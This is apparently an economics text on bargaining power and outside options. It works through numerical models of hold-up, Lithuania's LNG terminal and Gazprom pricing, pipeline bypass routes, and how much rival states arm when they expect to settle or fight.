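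If half of the cheese-makers are weak, they cannot all imitate the strong ones, because the distributor would then make low offers. In the equilibrium that Goldlücke and Schmitz derive, half of the weak cheese-makers imitate the strong ones, and the distributor responds to an investment of 2.25 with the low offer two thirds of the time. Strong cheese-makers refuse it, so a third of all negotiations fail. Each failure costs the pair 1.5, because the cheese sells for 4.5 elsewhere instead of 6. In a quarter of negotiations, a weak cheese-maker imitates a strong one, which raises the pair's net gain by 2. The average gain and the average loss are both 0.5, so they cancel. The gain from extra investment would exceed the loss from failed deals if the alternatives were less valuable, and fall short of it if they were more valuable.

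Improving a seller's alternative can therefore reduce investment. If exactly a third of cheese-makers are weak, a small improvement in the strong ones' alternative leads the distributor to start risking low offers, and some weak cheese-makers then stop investing to imitate the strong ones.

Signalling is beneficial only because the investment also improves the product. Goldlücke and Schmitz leave to future work the case where the investment raises the outside value but does little inside the relationship. A professor who gives extra seminars to look more sought-after is closer to that case, and her university gains nothing from the extra effort.

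### How much of the spending is waste?

The opening calculation of waste assumed that talks never fail. If they fail with probability p even though both parties want a deal, an extra dollar of fallback is worth p to the pair and (1 + p)/2 to its owner. With a cost of x²/80, the pair does best if each party raises its fallback by 40p, but each chooses 20(1 + p). If the chance of failure is one in five, these amounts are 8 and 24. Insuring against failure therefore justifies spending 0.8 per party, but each spends 7.2.

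Looking elsewhere can also reveal a better partner. Aköz and colleagues assume that the professor is always worth more to her own university than any outside offer she could attract. If another university could make better use of her, her search might raise total output, and an early offer that stopped the search would prevent a worthwhile move.

An unused alternative can also protect an investor from hold-up. In the previous section's example, the pair's net gain rose from 3 to 3.75 when the cheese-maker could preserve half of the added value by selling elsewhere. Finding other outlets is therefore worth 0.75 to the pair, even if the cheese-maker never uses them. But the outlets raise the cheese-maker's own profit from 1 to 2.25, so it would pay up to 1.25 for them, and any spending above 0.75 is waste.

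Spending on outside options may also damage goodwill between people. Aköz and colleagues describe an experiment by Morita and Servátka (2013) in which standard theory predicted that a seller would gain by investing in one. The results supported the idea that trading partners become less generous when they see such an investment as opportunistic.

The amount of waste also changes under the outside-option principle, where an alternative affects the split only if someone would take it. The cheese-maker and the distributor would then receive 70 each, because neither alternative is worth that much. The distributor could best improve its alternative by raising it from 40 to 80 at a cost of 20. That would leave it with 60, less than 70, so it spends nothing. The cheese-maker spends nothing either. But if the distributor starts with an alternative worth 60 and is the only one able to improve it,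 it spends 20 to raise it to 100, which the cheese-maker has to match. The distributor gains 10 after costs, but spends four times as much as it would under the equal split.

De Meza and Lockwood (1998) showed in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?* that the same principle can reverse the advice on who should own an asset. They found that the standard results hold when managers can do other work during negotiations, but that when taking another job ends the talks, someone with an important investment to make should sometimes not own the assets they work with.

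*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) illustrates this with a chef and a skipper who can run a luxury cruise worth 80. By spending 11 on studying charts, the skipper can raise its value to 100. If they separate, a skipper who owns the yacht earns 50, or 60 after studying the charts. A chef who owns it earns 50 either way, and whoever has no yacht earns 20. The skipper's gain from studying the charts, before the cost of 11, is as follows:

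| How alternatives affect the split | Skipper owns the yacht | Chef owns the yacht |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts | 15: invests | 10: does not invest |
| They count only if someone would take them | 10: does not invest | 20: invests |

In the bottom row, a skipper who owns the yacht receives only the value of the alternative, which rises by 10. If the chef owns the yacht, she receives her 50 and the skipper keeps all of the extra 20 from the charts.

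This reversal depends on the skipper keeping the whole investment if the two separate. Suppose the skipper also modifies the keel, which raises the cost of investing to 16 and makes the yacht worth 10 more to its owner after a separation. If the chef owns the yacht, the modified keel raises her alternative to 60, and the skipper's gain falls from 20 to 10. If the skipper owns it, the skipper's alternative rises from 50 to 70, which more than covers the cost of 16. The skipper should then own the yacht after all.

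## Do firms and states build alternatives to get better terms?

Firms rarely disclose what they spend on a second supplier or what they then gain from the first. Governments disclose more because they have to account for public money. One of the best-documented cases is a floating gas terminal that Lithuania opened in 2014 at the port of Klaipėda.

An alternative can repay its cost without improving anyone's bargaining position. Suppose the distributor helps a second dairy start making cheese. If the cheese-maker then cuts its price and the distributor keeps buying from it, the distributor has gained from bargaining. If the distributor switches to the second dairy because it is cheaper, the gain comes from ordinary competition. If a fire closes the cheese-maker and the second dairy fills the gap, the alternative has served as insurance. The Klaipėda gas terminal has probably brought Lithuania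 some of each benefit at different times.

### The terminal at Klaipėda

Before the terminal opened, Lithuania bought all its gas from Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled exporter. The terminal is a moored ship that receives liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled so that tankers can carry it, and turns it back into gas for the pipelines. According to the European Commission's *State aid SA.36740 (2013/NN)* (2013), the Lithuanian parliament chose an LNG terminal in 2007 to secure the country's gas supply. By April 2012, Prime Minister Andrius Kubilius was also giving a bargaining motive. 15min's *Lithuanian Government* (2012) reports that he predicted the terminal would force Gazprom to lower its prices.

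The Commission put the cost of the infrastructure at €508 million in present value, including the lease and later purchase of the ship. Gas users pay for much of this through a levy on the transmission price. The terminal can process 4 billion cubic metres a year, more than the 2.6 billion that Lithuania consumed in 2014, so in principle it could replace Gazprom entirely. It has to process some gas all year to stay in working order, so Lithuania required its heat and power producers to buy 0.54 billion cubic metres of LNG a year, about a fifth of national consumption. It signed a five-year contract for that amount with the Norwegian company Statoil.

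That obligation became expensive when demand for gas fell. Lithuania cut the minimum by a third in 2016 and began compensating the state-owned importer for its losses. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.44678 (2018/N)* (2018) puts this compensation at €277 million for 2016 to 2024.

Gazprom cut its gas price for Lithuania before any LNG arrived there. The Nordic Investment Bank's *Klaipeda LNG terminal* reports that in early 2014 Lithuania was paying 36 per cent more for Russian gas than the average wholesale price at the German border. Interfax's *Lietuvos Dujos, Gazprom agree gas price cut* (2014) reports that on 8 May the gas company Lietuvos Dujos announced that Gazprom had agreed to a "significant reduction". The prospect of competition from LNG might explain the cut, but delivered LNG can't, because the first tanker didn't reach Klaipėda until 28 October.

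The size of Gazprom's price cut is uncertain because the companies didn't publish the price. The Lithuanian regulator confirmed an average reduction of 20 per cent for households that bought from Lietuvos Dujos. The Lithuania Tribune's *Russia's hold on the Baltics loosens* gives a fall from $500 to $370 per thousand cubic metres, which is 26 per cent. But TASS's *Lithuania's Lietuvos Dujos agrees on lower gas price with Gazprom* (2014) gives an average price for the Baltic states of $426 in the first quarter of 2014, and a fall from $426 to $370 is only 13 per cent. The Lithuania Tribune expected Statoil's LNG to cost between $328 and $366. If that estimate was right, Gazprom cut its price almost to that of the alternative, as the outside-option principle predicts.

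### What else could explain the price cut

Gazprom had other reasons to lower Lithuania's price. In 2012 Lithuania had taken it to arbitration in Stockholm, claiming €1.45 billion for unlawful price increases since 2004. That September, the European Union began investigating Gazprom on suspicion of overcharging and blocking rival suppliers (The Moscow Times, 2014). German and Italian buyers had also won lower prices from Gazprom in the preceding years, so Lithuania's price cut may have been part of a broader series of concessions.

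OSW's *Russia-Lithuania* (2014), an analysis from a Polish research centre, attributes much of the price cut to the legal dispute. By its account, two thirds of the 20 per cent cut was compensation for earlier charges, backdated to 2013, and only a third, or about 7 percentage points, was a new concession. OSW also suggests that Gazprom hoped a friendlier attitude would count in its favour with the European Commission.

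The lawsuit alone doesn't explain the timing, though. TASS's *Lithuania to pay 20% less for Russian gas* mentions reports that Gazprom had been willing to lower the price if Lithuania withdrew the claim. Lithuania got its reduction in May 2014 without withdrawing it. Its position had improved in the meantime, plausibly because a terminal was due to open within months, shortly before the old supply contract expired. It is hard to conclude more from one country and one price change.

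Whether the terminal paid for itself through lower gas prices depends on how much of the price cut it caused. *Reducing Energy Reliance*, in Per Concordiam, puts the terminal's annual cost to consumers at €108 million, or roughly $145 million at the mid-2014 exchange rate. Lithuania needed about 2 billion cubic metres of gas a year beyond its compulsory LNG. If all of that came from Gazprom and every buyer got the lower price, a cut from $500 to $370 saved $260 million a year, and the terminal had to cause more than half of the cut to cover its cost. If the true starting price was $426, the saving was about $112 million, less than the terminal's cost even if the terminal caused the entire cut.

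Hinchey, in *The Impact of Securing Alternative Energy Sources on Russian-European Natural Gas Pricing*, reaches a more favourable result. She estimates that the discount was 23 per cent and more than offset the yearly cost of acquiring the ship. But the ship is only part of the total cost, and the comparison does not show how much of the discount Lithuania would have won without the ship.

The terminal's later use is easier to interpret. According to the Lithuanian regulator's figures in Paipoliene (2024), *LNG Contracts & LNG Benchmarking*, LNG made up 45 per cent of the country's gas imports in 2017, 35 per cent in 2018 and 65 per cent in 2019. The IEA's *Lithuania Natural Gas Security Policy* reports that the terminal ran at 49 per cent of its capacity in 2019, its highest rate until then. By that time, Lithuanian buyers were routinely using a second source. The LNG share rose to 78 per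 cent in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and to 84 per cent in 2023. The terminal was worth far more as insurance in those years than any discount negotiated in 2014.

### What a second supplier costs

Buying from two suppliers at once is called *dual sourcing*. Lithuania built an LNG terminal it could use if Gazprom's price rose too high, and it also promised to buy LNG regardless of the price. *LNG import quotas in Lithuania* (Schulte and Weiser, 2019) shows that such a promise can benefit the buyers even if LNG is more expensive. The paper analyses a country that first fixes a quantity of expensive imports, after which a dominant, low-cost supplier decides how much to sell there.

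Suppose a country would buy no gas at a price of $100 and one more unit for each dollar the price falls. The dominant supplier's gas costs it $20 a unit, while LNG costs $65. With no LNG in the market, the supplier earns most by charging $60 and selling 40 units. The right to buy LNG at $65 gives the country no leverage, because nobody would use it when the supplier charges only $60. But if the country commits to importing 20 units of LNG, the supplier faces a smaller market and earns most by charging $50 and selling 30 units. The country then resells its LNG at $50 and loses $15 on each unit.

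| | Dominant supplier only | With 20 units of LNG |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 50 |
| Dominant supplier sells | 40 | 30 |
| Buyers' gain, after the loss on LNG | 800 | 950 |
| Dominant supplier's profit | 1,600 | 900 |
| Together | 2,400 | 1,850 |

The buyers' gain, the difference between what the gas is worth to them and what they pay for it, rises by 150 even after they cover the 300 lost on the LNG. The supplier loses 700, so the two sides together are 550 worse off, not counting the cost of a terminal. Most of that loss comes from buying 20 units at 65 that the existing supplier could have produced for 20. Schulte (2019) stresses that such a quota can benefit the buyers even when LNG costs more than the old monopoly price, as it does here. It no longer does so when the gap in costs is too wide, and with these numbers no quota would help the buyers if LNG cost 80 or more.

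The first supplier's cost per unit also rises because it sells less. If it has fixed costs of 300, they come to 7.50 a unit when it sells 40 units and 10 when it sells 30. The second supplier also has fixed costs to spread, often over even fewer units. At Klaipėda, the fixed costs were spread over a shrinking quantity of gas, and the Commission reports that the burden on the heat and power producers became unsustainable before Lithuania spread it over all gas users.

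Smaller orders also give the first supplier less reason to cut its costs. Lowering its unit cost by a dollar is worth about $40 to the supplier when it sells 40 units but only about $30 when it sells 30, so at the lower volume it will turn down an improvement that costs $35. This result depends on the buyer fixing the second supplier's quantity in advance. If the buyer instead gives more of its orders to whichever supplier is cheaper, cutting costs also wins a supplier more orders, and dual sourcing can strengthen the incentive to improve.

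Hinchey uses European gas contracts to estimate how alternative supplies affect price. She models the price as the result of Nash bargaining between parties of unequal strength, in which a buyer can threaten to replace Russian gas with other supplies. In her data, countries that depended more on Russian gas paid more for it on average. Using the model, she predicts that Gazprom's price would fall by around 11 per cent if Latvia followed Lithuania and bought 20 per cent of its gas from Norway. The estimate rests largely on comparisons between countries, and those with many suppliers also tend to have better pipelines and more open gas markets. Some of the 11 per cent may therefore reflect ordinary competition.

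Latvia would also need a way to get the gas. *Market power and long-term gas contracts* (Chyong, Reiner and Aggarwal, 2021) simulates the gas market and finds that access to LNG alone isn't enough to counterbalance Gazprom in central and eastern Europe. The countries there also need to be well connected by pipelines that can carry gas in both directions.

Ikonnikova and Zwart (2014), in *Trade Quotas and Buyer Power*, find that quotas on trade between particular buyers and sellers can improve buyers' bargaining positions, because one buyer's contract affects the terms that others get. However, a limit on all buyers' combined trade never makes the buyers better off.

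### Pipelines that strengthen a seller without carrying gas

Lithuania had some leverage over Gazprom even before it built the terminal, because Russian gas for the exclave of Kaliningrad crosses its territory. Hinchey, in *Gazprom Pricing in the Baltic States*, finds that Gazprom charged the Baltic countries less than a pure monopolist would have, and considers Kaliningrad's dependence on them a likely reason. Russia depended even more on Ukraine and Belarus, which its gas had to cross to reach western Europe, and it responded by planning new routes.

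Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power the Eurasian Supply Chain for Natural Gas*, estimate what those routes were worth in bargaining. They divide the profit from the gas trade using the *Shapley value*, a rule for bargains among more than two parties. Each party's share is the amount it adds to the profit when it joins the project, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Two parties who can earn nothing apart each get half, as under the equal split.

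Suppose first that all routes cost the same. If gas can only go through Ukraine, Russia and Ukraine get half each. Adding a route that crosses both Belarus and Poland cuts Ukraine's share to a quarter. Ukraine joins after Russia in half of the possible orders, but in half of those cases Belarus and Poland have already joined, so Ukraine adds nothing. Russia gets seven twelfths, and Belarus and Poland get a twelfth each. If Russia can also lay a pipeline straight to its customers, it needs nobody else and keeps everything.

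Real routes differ in cost. The most expensive option was Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Each unit of its capacity would need at least twice the capital of a new pipeline on land. Even so, Hubert and Ikonnikova calculate that Russia could earn 57 per cent of the maximum joint profit using Nord Stream alone. With Belarus and Poland it could earn 89 per cent, and with Ukraine as well, 100 per cent. Russia's share is then roughly 57 plus seven twelfths of the next 32 points plus half of the last 11, or 81 per cent. Their full model, with seven countries, gives similar figures:

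| Share of profit (%) | Existing pipelines only | With the option of Nord Stream | All new routes, available at once | All new routes, after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 57.1 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 74.5 |
| Ukraine | 31.8 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Belarus | 11.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Other countries | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The existing pipelines in this model can carry all the gas that is profitable to sell. If the countries cooperate, none of the new routes carries any gas, but Russia still gains 25 points from being able to build them. The threat to build is credible because Nord Stream would be profitable for Russia by itself if the talks collapsed. The last column assumes that a new pipeline takes four years to build and that the parties discount future income at 10 per cent a year. The transit countries then recover part of their share because they can block the existing pipelines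 during construction.

Hubert and Ikonnikova compare these predictions with Russia's deals with Ukraine and Belarus around 2001 and 2002. They add up the transit fees and the discounts that the two countries received on their own gas, and allow for Russia's costs. Their preferred estimates are 17.0 to 22.4 per cent of the profit for Ukraine and 5.7 to 6.5 per cent for Belarus. Both ranges lie between the predictions for existing pipelines and for routes available at once, and are close to the prediction for routes available after a delay. This support is modest because the estimates cover two countries at one time and depend on a guess about what each would have paid for gas if it had carried none for Russia.

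Bypass, a pipeline Russia promoted in the late 1990s, fits the model less well. It would have avoided Ukraine by crossing Belarus, Poland and Slovakia. In the model, Bypass alone would cut Ukraine's share from 31.8 to 23.5 per cent. Once the other routes are available, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to Russia's share, yet shelving it was one of Russia's concessions to Ukraine in the 2001 deal. Ukraine may have taken Nord Stream less seriously at that time, when Russia's western partners were still balking at the cost.

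It seems odd that a Russian and German consortium announced Nord Stream's construction in 2005 if the option to build it was already so valuable. Hubert and Ikonnikova point to the difficulty of making lasting agreements. A transit country that accepts a small share today can demand more once Russia has spent money on pipelines across its land, which is the hold-up problem. In their earlier work, this gives Russia a strong incentive to overinvest in expensive pipelines such as Nord Stream and underinvest in cheap repairs to the Ukrainian system. In later work by Hubert and Suleymanova, parties that deal with each other repeatedly can avoid this problem. Russia can put off the wasteful pipeline as long as the transit countries accept modest terms, and build it if they stop.

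### Stockpiles and the ability to wait

A party can also improve its terms by making delay less painful for itself. A manufacturer that expects a strike may fill its warehouse beforehand. Suppose production is worth 100 a week to the firm and its workers together, and neither side earns anything during a strike. Under the equal split, each side would get 50. If the firm can earn 30 a week by selling from stock, and the stock will last longer than the workers can hold out, its share rises to 65. The stock has to be large, because a three-week supply gives the firm little leverage over workers who can hold out for eight. Building it up may also require overtime, which gives the workers extra savings to live on during a strike.

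Before 2014, Lithuania could not easily wait out a gas dispute, because it had no storage of its own and the nearest site was in Latvia. Disputes between Russia and Ukraine showed the risk. When the two countries failed to agree in January 2009, gas stopped flowing along the main transit route for two weeks, and heating systems failed in parts of the Balkans. But waiting also hurt the seller. In a similar dispute in 2006, Russia backed down quickly when western buyers complained, because it didn't want to lose its reputation as a reliable supplier.

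Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, raise the same problem for buyers outside China. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them. It announced wider controls in October, then suspended the wider controls in November as part of a truce with the United States. A stockpile can carry a manufacturer through a gap in deliveries, but new mines and refineries take years, so it is most useful to a buyer that is also developing another source. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense supported another source by guaranteeing the American producer MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. Like Lithuania's compulsory LNG purchases, the guarantee keeps the alternative in business even if the dominant supplier cuts its price. Both governments made concessions in the truce, so the suspension doesn't show whether American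 preparations had improved the terms.

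## How much do rivals arm when they expect to settle?

Rivals buy weapons to strengthen their position in a negotiation even when they have no wish to fight. These weapons produce nothing if the two sides settle, whereas Lithuania's terminal could deliver gas whatever happened in the talks with Gazprom. Economists study this kind of spending with the *guns-versus-butter* model, which Jack Hirshleifer introduced in 1988. In the model, each side divides its resources between arms and production. The "guns" can also be lawyers, lobbyists, or anything else that costs money and improves a side's chance of winning.

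*Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) models two sides, A and B, that dispute a prize worth T, such as an oilfield. They first choose simultaneously how much to spend on arms, eA and eB. Each then decides whether to fight or negotiate. If both negotiate, they divide the prize; otherwise, there is a war. The two sides cannot sign an enforceable contract to limit their arms, and neither can recover what it has spent on them. Hirshleifer called a settlement between rivals armed in this way an *armed peace*.

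A *contest success function* gives each side's chance of winning a war, based on how much both sides arm. In the most common version, A wins with probability eA/(eA + eB), where eA and eB are what A and B spend on arms. If A spends 30 and B spends 10, A wins three times out of four. Doubling both amounts leaves the odds unchanged. If neither side arms, each has an even chance.

### Arming for a better share

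Suppose the prize is worth 100, the two sides have equal arms, and a war would destroy 40 of the prize. Each side then expects to get 30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. Which of these divisions they choose depends on their division rule. Skaperdas considers rules that divide a fraction g of the prize in proportion to arms and the rest equally:

A's share = g × eA/(eA + eB) + (1 − g)/2

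A's payoff is this share of T, plus its other resources, minus eA. One more dollar of arms raises A's chance of winning by eB/(eA + eB)², which raises the value of its share by gT × eB/(eA + eB)². A keeps buying arms until this gain falls to a dollar. B faces the same calculation, so both spend the same amount, e. The gain from another dollar is then gT/(4e), which equals one dollar when e = gT/4. Each side gets half of the prize and pays gT/4 for arms, which leaves it with (2 − g)T/4 plus its other resources.

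With T = 100, the results are as follows:

| Weight on arms, g | Each side spends | Each side keeps of the prize, after paying for arms | Spent on arms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The rivals divide the prize equally in every row, so all their spending on arms is wasted. They fall into the same trap as the cheese-maker and the distributor, who raised their fallbacks at the same time. As long as both can afford it, a poor state spends as much as a rich one, because a dollar of arms gains either of them the same amount of the prize.

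### Does a more destructive war mean fewer arms?

If the two sides split the surplus equally, their fallbacks determine the weight g. Suppose again that 60 of the prize would survive a war, and let p be A's chance of winning. A's fallback is 60p, B's is 60(1 − p), and the surplus is the 40 that a war would destroy. A gets its fallback plus half the surplus, or 60p + 20, which is the rule with g = 0.6. In general, g equals the fraction of the prize that would survive a war. If only 20 would survive, g would be 0.2, and each side would spend 5 on arms and keep 45.

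A more destructive war reduces arming in this model because it would leave less for the winner to take. Skaperdas notes that every standard bargaining solution that treats the two sides alike, including Nash's, gives the same result here.

Expecting a settlement doesn't itself reduce arming. Rivals certain to fight over the surviving 60 would also spend 15 each, but would expect to end up with 15 instead of 35. If they settled by dividing the whole prize according to the odds of winning (g = 1), they would spend 25 each, more than for a war, but would still end up with 25 each instead of the 15 they would expect from fighting.

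Destruction reduces arming here because it reduces what the winner gets. Arms improve a side's chance of winning instead of losing, so their value depends on the difference between the two outcomes. Under an equal split of the surplus, each side spends a quarter of that difference. The same total damage of 40 can therefore have different effects, depending on who bears it:

| Who bears the damage of 40 | Winner gets | Loser gets | Difference | Each side spends | Each side keeps after a settlement |
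|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner, through a smaller prize | 60 | 0 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| Both sides, 20 each | 80 | −20 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| The loser | 100 | −40 | 140 | 35 | 15 |

If the loser bears the damage, a more destructive war leads to more arming, because each side has more to fear from defeat. The prospect of the loser's government going to prison therefore encourages arming, whereas the prospect of a wrecked oilfield discourages it. Skaperdas uses a war in which the loser bears the damage to explain why rivals prefer to settle, since more damage to the loser widens the range of divisions that both sides would accept. Greater destruction can thus make war less attractive while increasing spending on arms.

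### Norms against threats

Anbarci and colleagues ask whether some established bargaining rules lead to less arming than others. They compare splitting the surplus equally with *equal sacrifice*, in which each side gives up the same amount from its ideal payoff. A side's ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to accept.

The two rules give the same result when the parties are dividing money. In the original bargain over 100, the cheese-maker's ideal was 60 and the distributor's was 80. If each gives up 20, they get 40 and 60, the same as under the equal split. The results differ when each additional piece of the prize is worth less than the one before, as with land when a farmer has limited labour to work it.

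Suppose A and B dispute 100 hectares, and a farm's output is ten times the square root of its area in hectares. With equal arms, each gets 50 hectares under either rule. Now suppose A's extra arms raise its chance of winning a war to 60 per cent. The winner would take all the land and produce 100, so the fallbacks are 60 for A and 40 for B. B would accept as little as 16 hectares, enough to produce 40, so A's ideal is to farm the other 84 and produce about 92. A would accept as little as 36 hectares, so B's ideal is to farm 64 and produce 80. The table also includes the *Kalai–Smorodinsky* solution, under which each side moves the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its ideal.

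| Rule | A's hectares | B's hectares | Hectares A gains from its extra arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the surplus | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61 | 39 | 11 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58 | 42 | 8 |

A's extra arms raise its own fallback by 10 and lower B's by 10, and under the equal split the outcome changes by the same amounts. Under equal sacrifice, the arms affect the outcome only through the ideals, which change less. A's ideal rises by 5, because the extra land would go to a farm that is already large, and B's falls by about 7.

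Anbarci and colleagues prove that two identical rivals arm most under the equal split, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Each rival gets half of the land under every rule, so both are best off under equal sacrifice, where they arm least. In their simulations, Nash's solution gave results much like those of Kalai–Smorodinsky.

This ranking can fail when the rivals differ, because the rule then also affects who gets more. Suppose A has better soldiers and wins 60 per cent of the time with equal arms. Replacing the equal split with equal sacrifice would leave A with about 6 fewer hectares if the odds stayed the same, so A would benefit only if it saved enough on arms to make up for the loss. In numerical examples by Anbarci and colleagues, no single rule was best for both sides once the rivals differed substantially. Neither the equal split nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was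 ever best for both. Equal sacrifice also did better when the disputed land was important to the two sides.

Anbarci and colleagues use these results to explain why diplomats condemn threats while their governments buy weapons. For example, they cite Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces the threat or use of force, although Japan has armed "self-defense" forces. Although such statements can seem hypocritical, they give each side less reason to arm if they lead both to expect a settlement that depends less on military strength.

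The proof shows that such a norm would be useful, but not that condemning threats is enough to maintain it. By the time talks begin, a well-armed state has already paid for its weapons and would gain from a division that gives weapons more weight. Its rival can foresee this and may arm despite the norm. The norm works only if both sides expect it to be followed in the negotiation.

Even so, Skaperdas argues that norms can affect how much purely self-interested states arm. Realists in political science hold that military power largely determines how states fare, while constructivists emphasise shared norms. In the model, power determines which settlements both sides prefer to war, and norms can determine which of those settlements they choose.

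### Rivals who trade

A rival is also worth more as a trading partner than as a defeated enemy if the two sides produce different things. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds this to the model. Two countries each start with R units of a resource such as land or oil. Whatever they don't use for arms goes into a common pool, which they then dispute. The winner of a war takes the whole pool but has nobody to trade with. If the countries settle, they divide the pool, make different goods from it and trade.

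If rivals expect a war, each spends half of its resources, R, on arms. If they expect to settle by splitting the surplus equally, they spend less the more they gain from trade. Let K be the factor by which trade multiplies the output from an equally divided pool. For rivals who arm, the paper's formulas reduce to spending of R/(1 + K) each. With no gains from trade, K is 1 and they still spend half. If trade raises output by 50 per cent, they spend 40 per cent of their resources, because resources are then worth more as inputs to goods they can trade.

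If trade at least doubles output, rivals who settle by equal sacrifice have no reason to arm. Half of the pool with a trading partner is then worth at least as much as the whole pool without one, so each country's ideal division leaves the other a substantial share and no longer depends on who would win a war.

The equal split is less reliable at preventing arming. When trade multiplies output by between two and four, both countries stay unarmed if each expects the other to, but both arm if each expects the other to arm. When trade multiplies output by more than four, both always arm, because a country that armed alone would receive more than half of the pool while its unarmed rival would still have enough to be a good trading partner. Nash's solution always leads to some arming.

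None of these rules leads to war when the countries deal with each other only once. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that this may change over several periods, because winning a war could strengthen a country in later disputes. They also describe the evidence on whether trade promotes peace as mixed.

### How far can rivals disarm?

Even if arms had no effect on the settlement, each side would still need some to make an attack on it unprofitable. Suppose again that a war would leave 60 of a prize worth 100, and that A and B plan to divide the prize equally without arming. If B has no arms, A can buy a few, win for certain and take 60, which is more than the 50 it would get from the settlement.

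Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, builds a model around this limit. In each period, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms can deter an attack or take territory, and they also influence how the states resolve other disputes. Both states would gain by limiting their military competition over those disputes, but they can do so only as long as neither would rather attack than continue the peace. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint".

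When a state pays for arms to deter an attack, peace becomes less valuable to it. It is then more tempted to attack, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. Paying for those arms makes peace less valuable to the rival too, so the first state has to arm further.

A one-period example based on Skaperdas's model shows how this feedback works. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a war would destroy a tenth of it, and the sides intend to divide it equally. If B holds e in arms, A can expect at most (√90 − √e)² from arming and attacking, net of its own spending on arms. If peace were worth the full 50 to A, B could deter an attack with arms of 5.8. But A must also spend 5.8 to deter B, so peace is worth only 44.2 to A, and B now needs 8.1. Once A matches this, B needs 9.1. Each side's arms eventually settle at 10.

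At that point, peace leaves each side with 40. If A attacked, it would do best to spend 20 on arms and would win two times out of three. That would give it an expected 60, or 40 after paying for the arms, which is no more than in peace. Without restraint, the equal split of the surplus would lead each side to spend 22.5, so cooperation could save each of them up to 12.5 but could not eliminate arms. Deterrence would require 5 each if a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and no arms if it would destroy half.

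Fearon contrasts this mechanism with the *security dilemma*, the standard explanation for costly arming between peaceful states. In that account, states that are content with their borders arm because they cannot be sure that others are too. The feedback in Fearon's model doesn't require this uncertainty. Two states could understand each other perfectly and still have to pay for deterrence, so reassurance about intentions would not by itself remove the cost.

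Rivals may not be able to restrain themselves even this much. In a repeated version of his model, Skaperdas assumes that they cannot. They divide a prize of T in every period unless they fight a war, in which case the winner keeps whatever survives of the prize from then on. Military strength affects the division of all future income, so the rivals spend more on arms. If a fraction f of the prize would survive a war, and a dollar in the next period is worth d dollars today, each side spends fT/(4(1 − d)) in every period of peace.

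With T = 100 and f = 0.6, each side spends 30 a period on arms if d is 0.5, twice as much as when they meet only once. If d is 0.6, armed peace requires each to spend 37.5, enough that both sides prefer to fight a single war and stop arming. They start to prefer war when d rises above about 0.57.

This reverses the familiar argument that people in repeated games cooperate more when they care more about the future, because they have more to lose from a breakdown. Skaperdas replies that the argument shows only that cooperation is possible. Such cooperation depends on each side trusting the other to follow a complicated plan of rewards and punishments, and he doubts that rivals who cannot enforce a disarmament contract would have that trust. In Fearon's model, states do manage some restraint. Together, the two models imply that concern for the future can help rivals limit their arms if they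 can coordinate on restraint, but raises the cost of peace if they don't coordinate.

### Laboratory evidence

In a bargaining experiment by Miettinen et al. (2019), players disagreed less when escalating a conflict cost more, and they escalated more often when the outcome of escalation was riskier. The results concern the choice between agreement and conflict, so they do not show how much players would spend beforehand to improve their odds in a conflict.

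*Why Can't We Be Friends?* examines payments that one player offers another to avoid a conflict. The offers were not binding, so a purely selfish player would take the money and fight anyway, but some players still used them to avoid fighting. Players were 44 per cent more likely to avoid conflict when they had earned their roles than when the roles were assigned at random. Proposers who had earned their role made larger offers, and larger offers made conflict less likely.

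However, proposers with earned roles spent more on the conflict when their offers failed, which offset the benefit of fighting less often. Skaperdas's model leaves out such spite because each side cares only about its own payoff. The model also has each side arm before bargaining, while players in the experiment spent on conflict after an offer had failed. The experiment therefore shows how a failed negotiation can affect spending on a fight, but not how much people arm to get a better settlement.

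The experiment in *The Costs of Conflict* is closer to the model. Pairs of players interact repeatedly, and in each round they choose how much to invest in arms and then whether to split a prize or fight for all of it. The study compares a model in which a war's destructiveness is fixed with one in which it depends on how much the two sides arm. Fixed destruction is a convenient assumption in Skaperdas's model, but heavily armed states can usually do more damage to an oilfield than lightly armed ones.

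These experiments do not isolate the effect of the division rule. An experiment could test Skaperdas's central result by having some pairs divide the prize equally whatever their arms and others divide it in proportion to arms, with fighting equally costly for both groups. The model predicts that pairs would spend more on arms when the rule gives arms more weight, even though equally armed pairs would receive the same shares under either rule.

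## When does building up strength provoke an attack?

The rivals in the previous section had finished arming before they bargained. But weapons can take years to build, and a rival that expects them may attack before they are ready. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) explains why a rival might attack even when both sides know exactly how strong each side is and that war is wasteful.

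Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods, and the rising state makes the offers. A war costs each side 10 and settles who gets the prize in both periods. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.7, but this probability will fall to 0.3 in the second period.

By backward induction, the second period comes first. The declining state would then expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a war, so the rising state offers it 20 and it accepts. In the first period, the most the rising state can do is hand over the whole 100, which makes the best possible peace worth 120 to the declining state. Attacking at once is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, so it attacks. The result depends on how far its chance of winning will fall:

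| Chance of winning in the second period | War now | Best peace | Declining state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130 | 140 | Settles |
| 0.4 | 130 | 130 | Is indifferent |
| 0.3 | 130 | 120 | Attacks |

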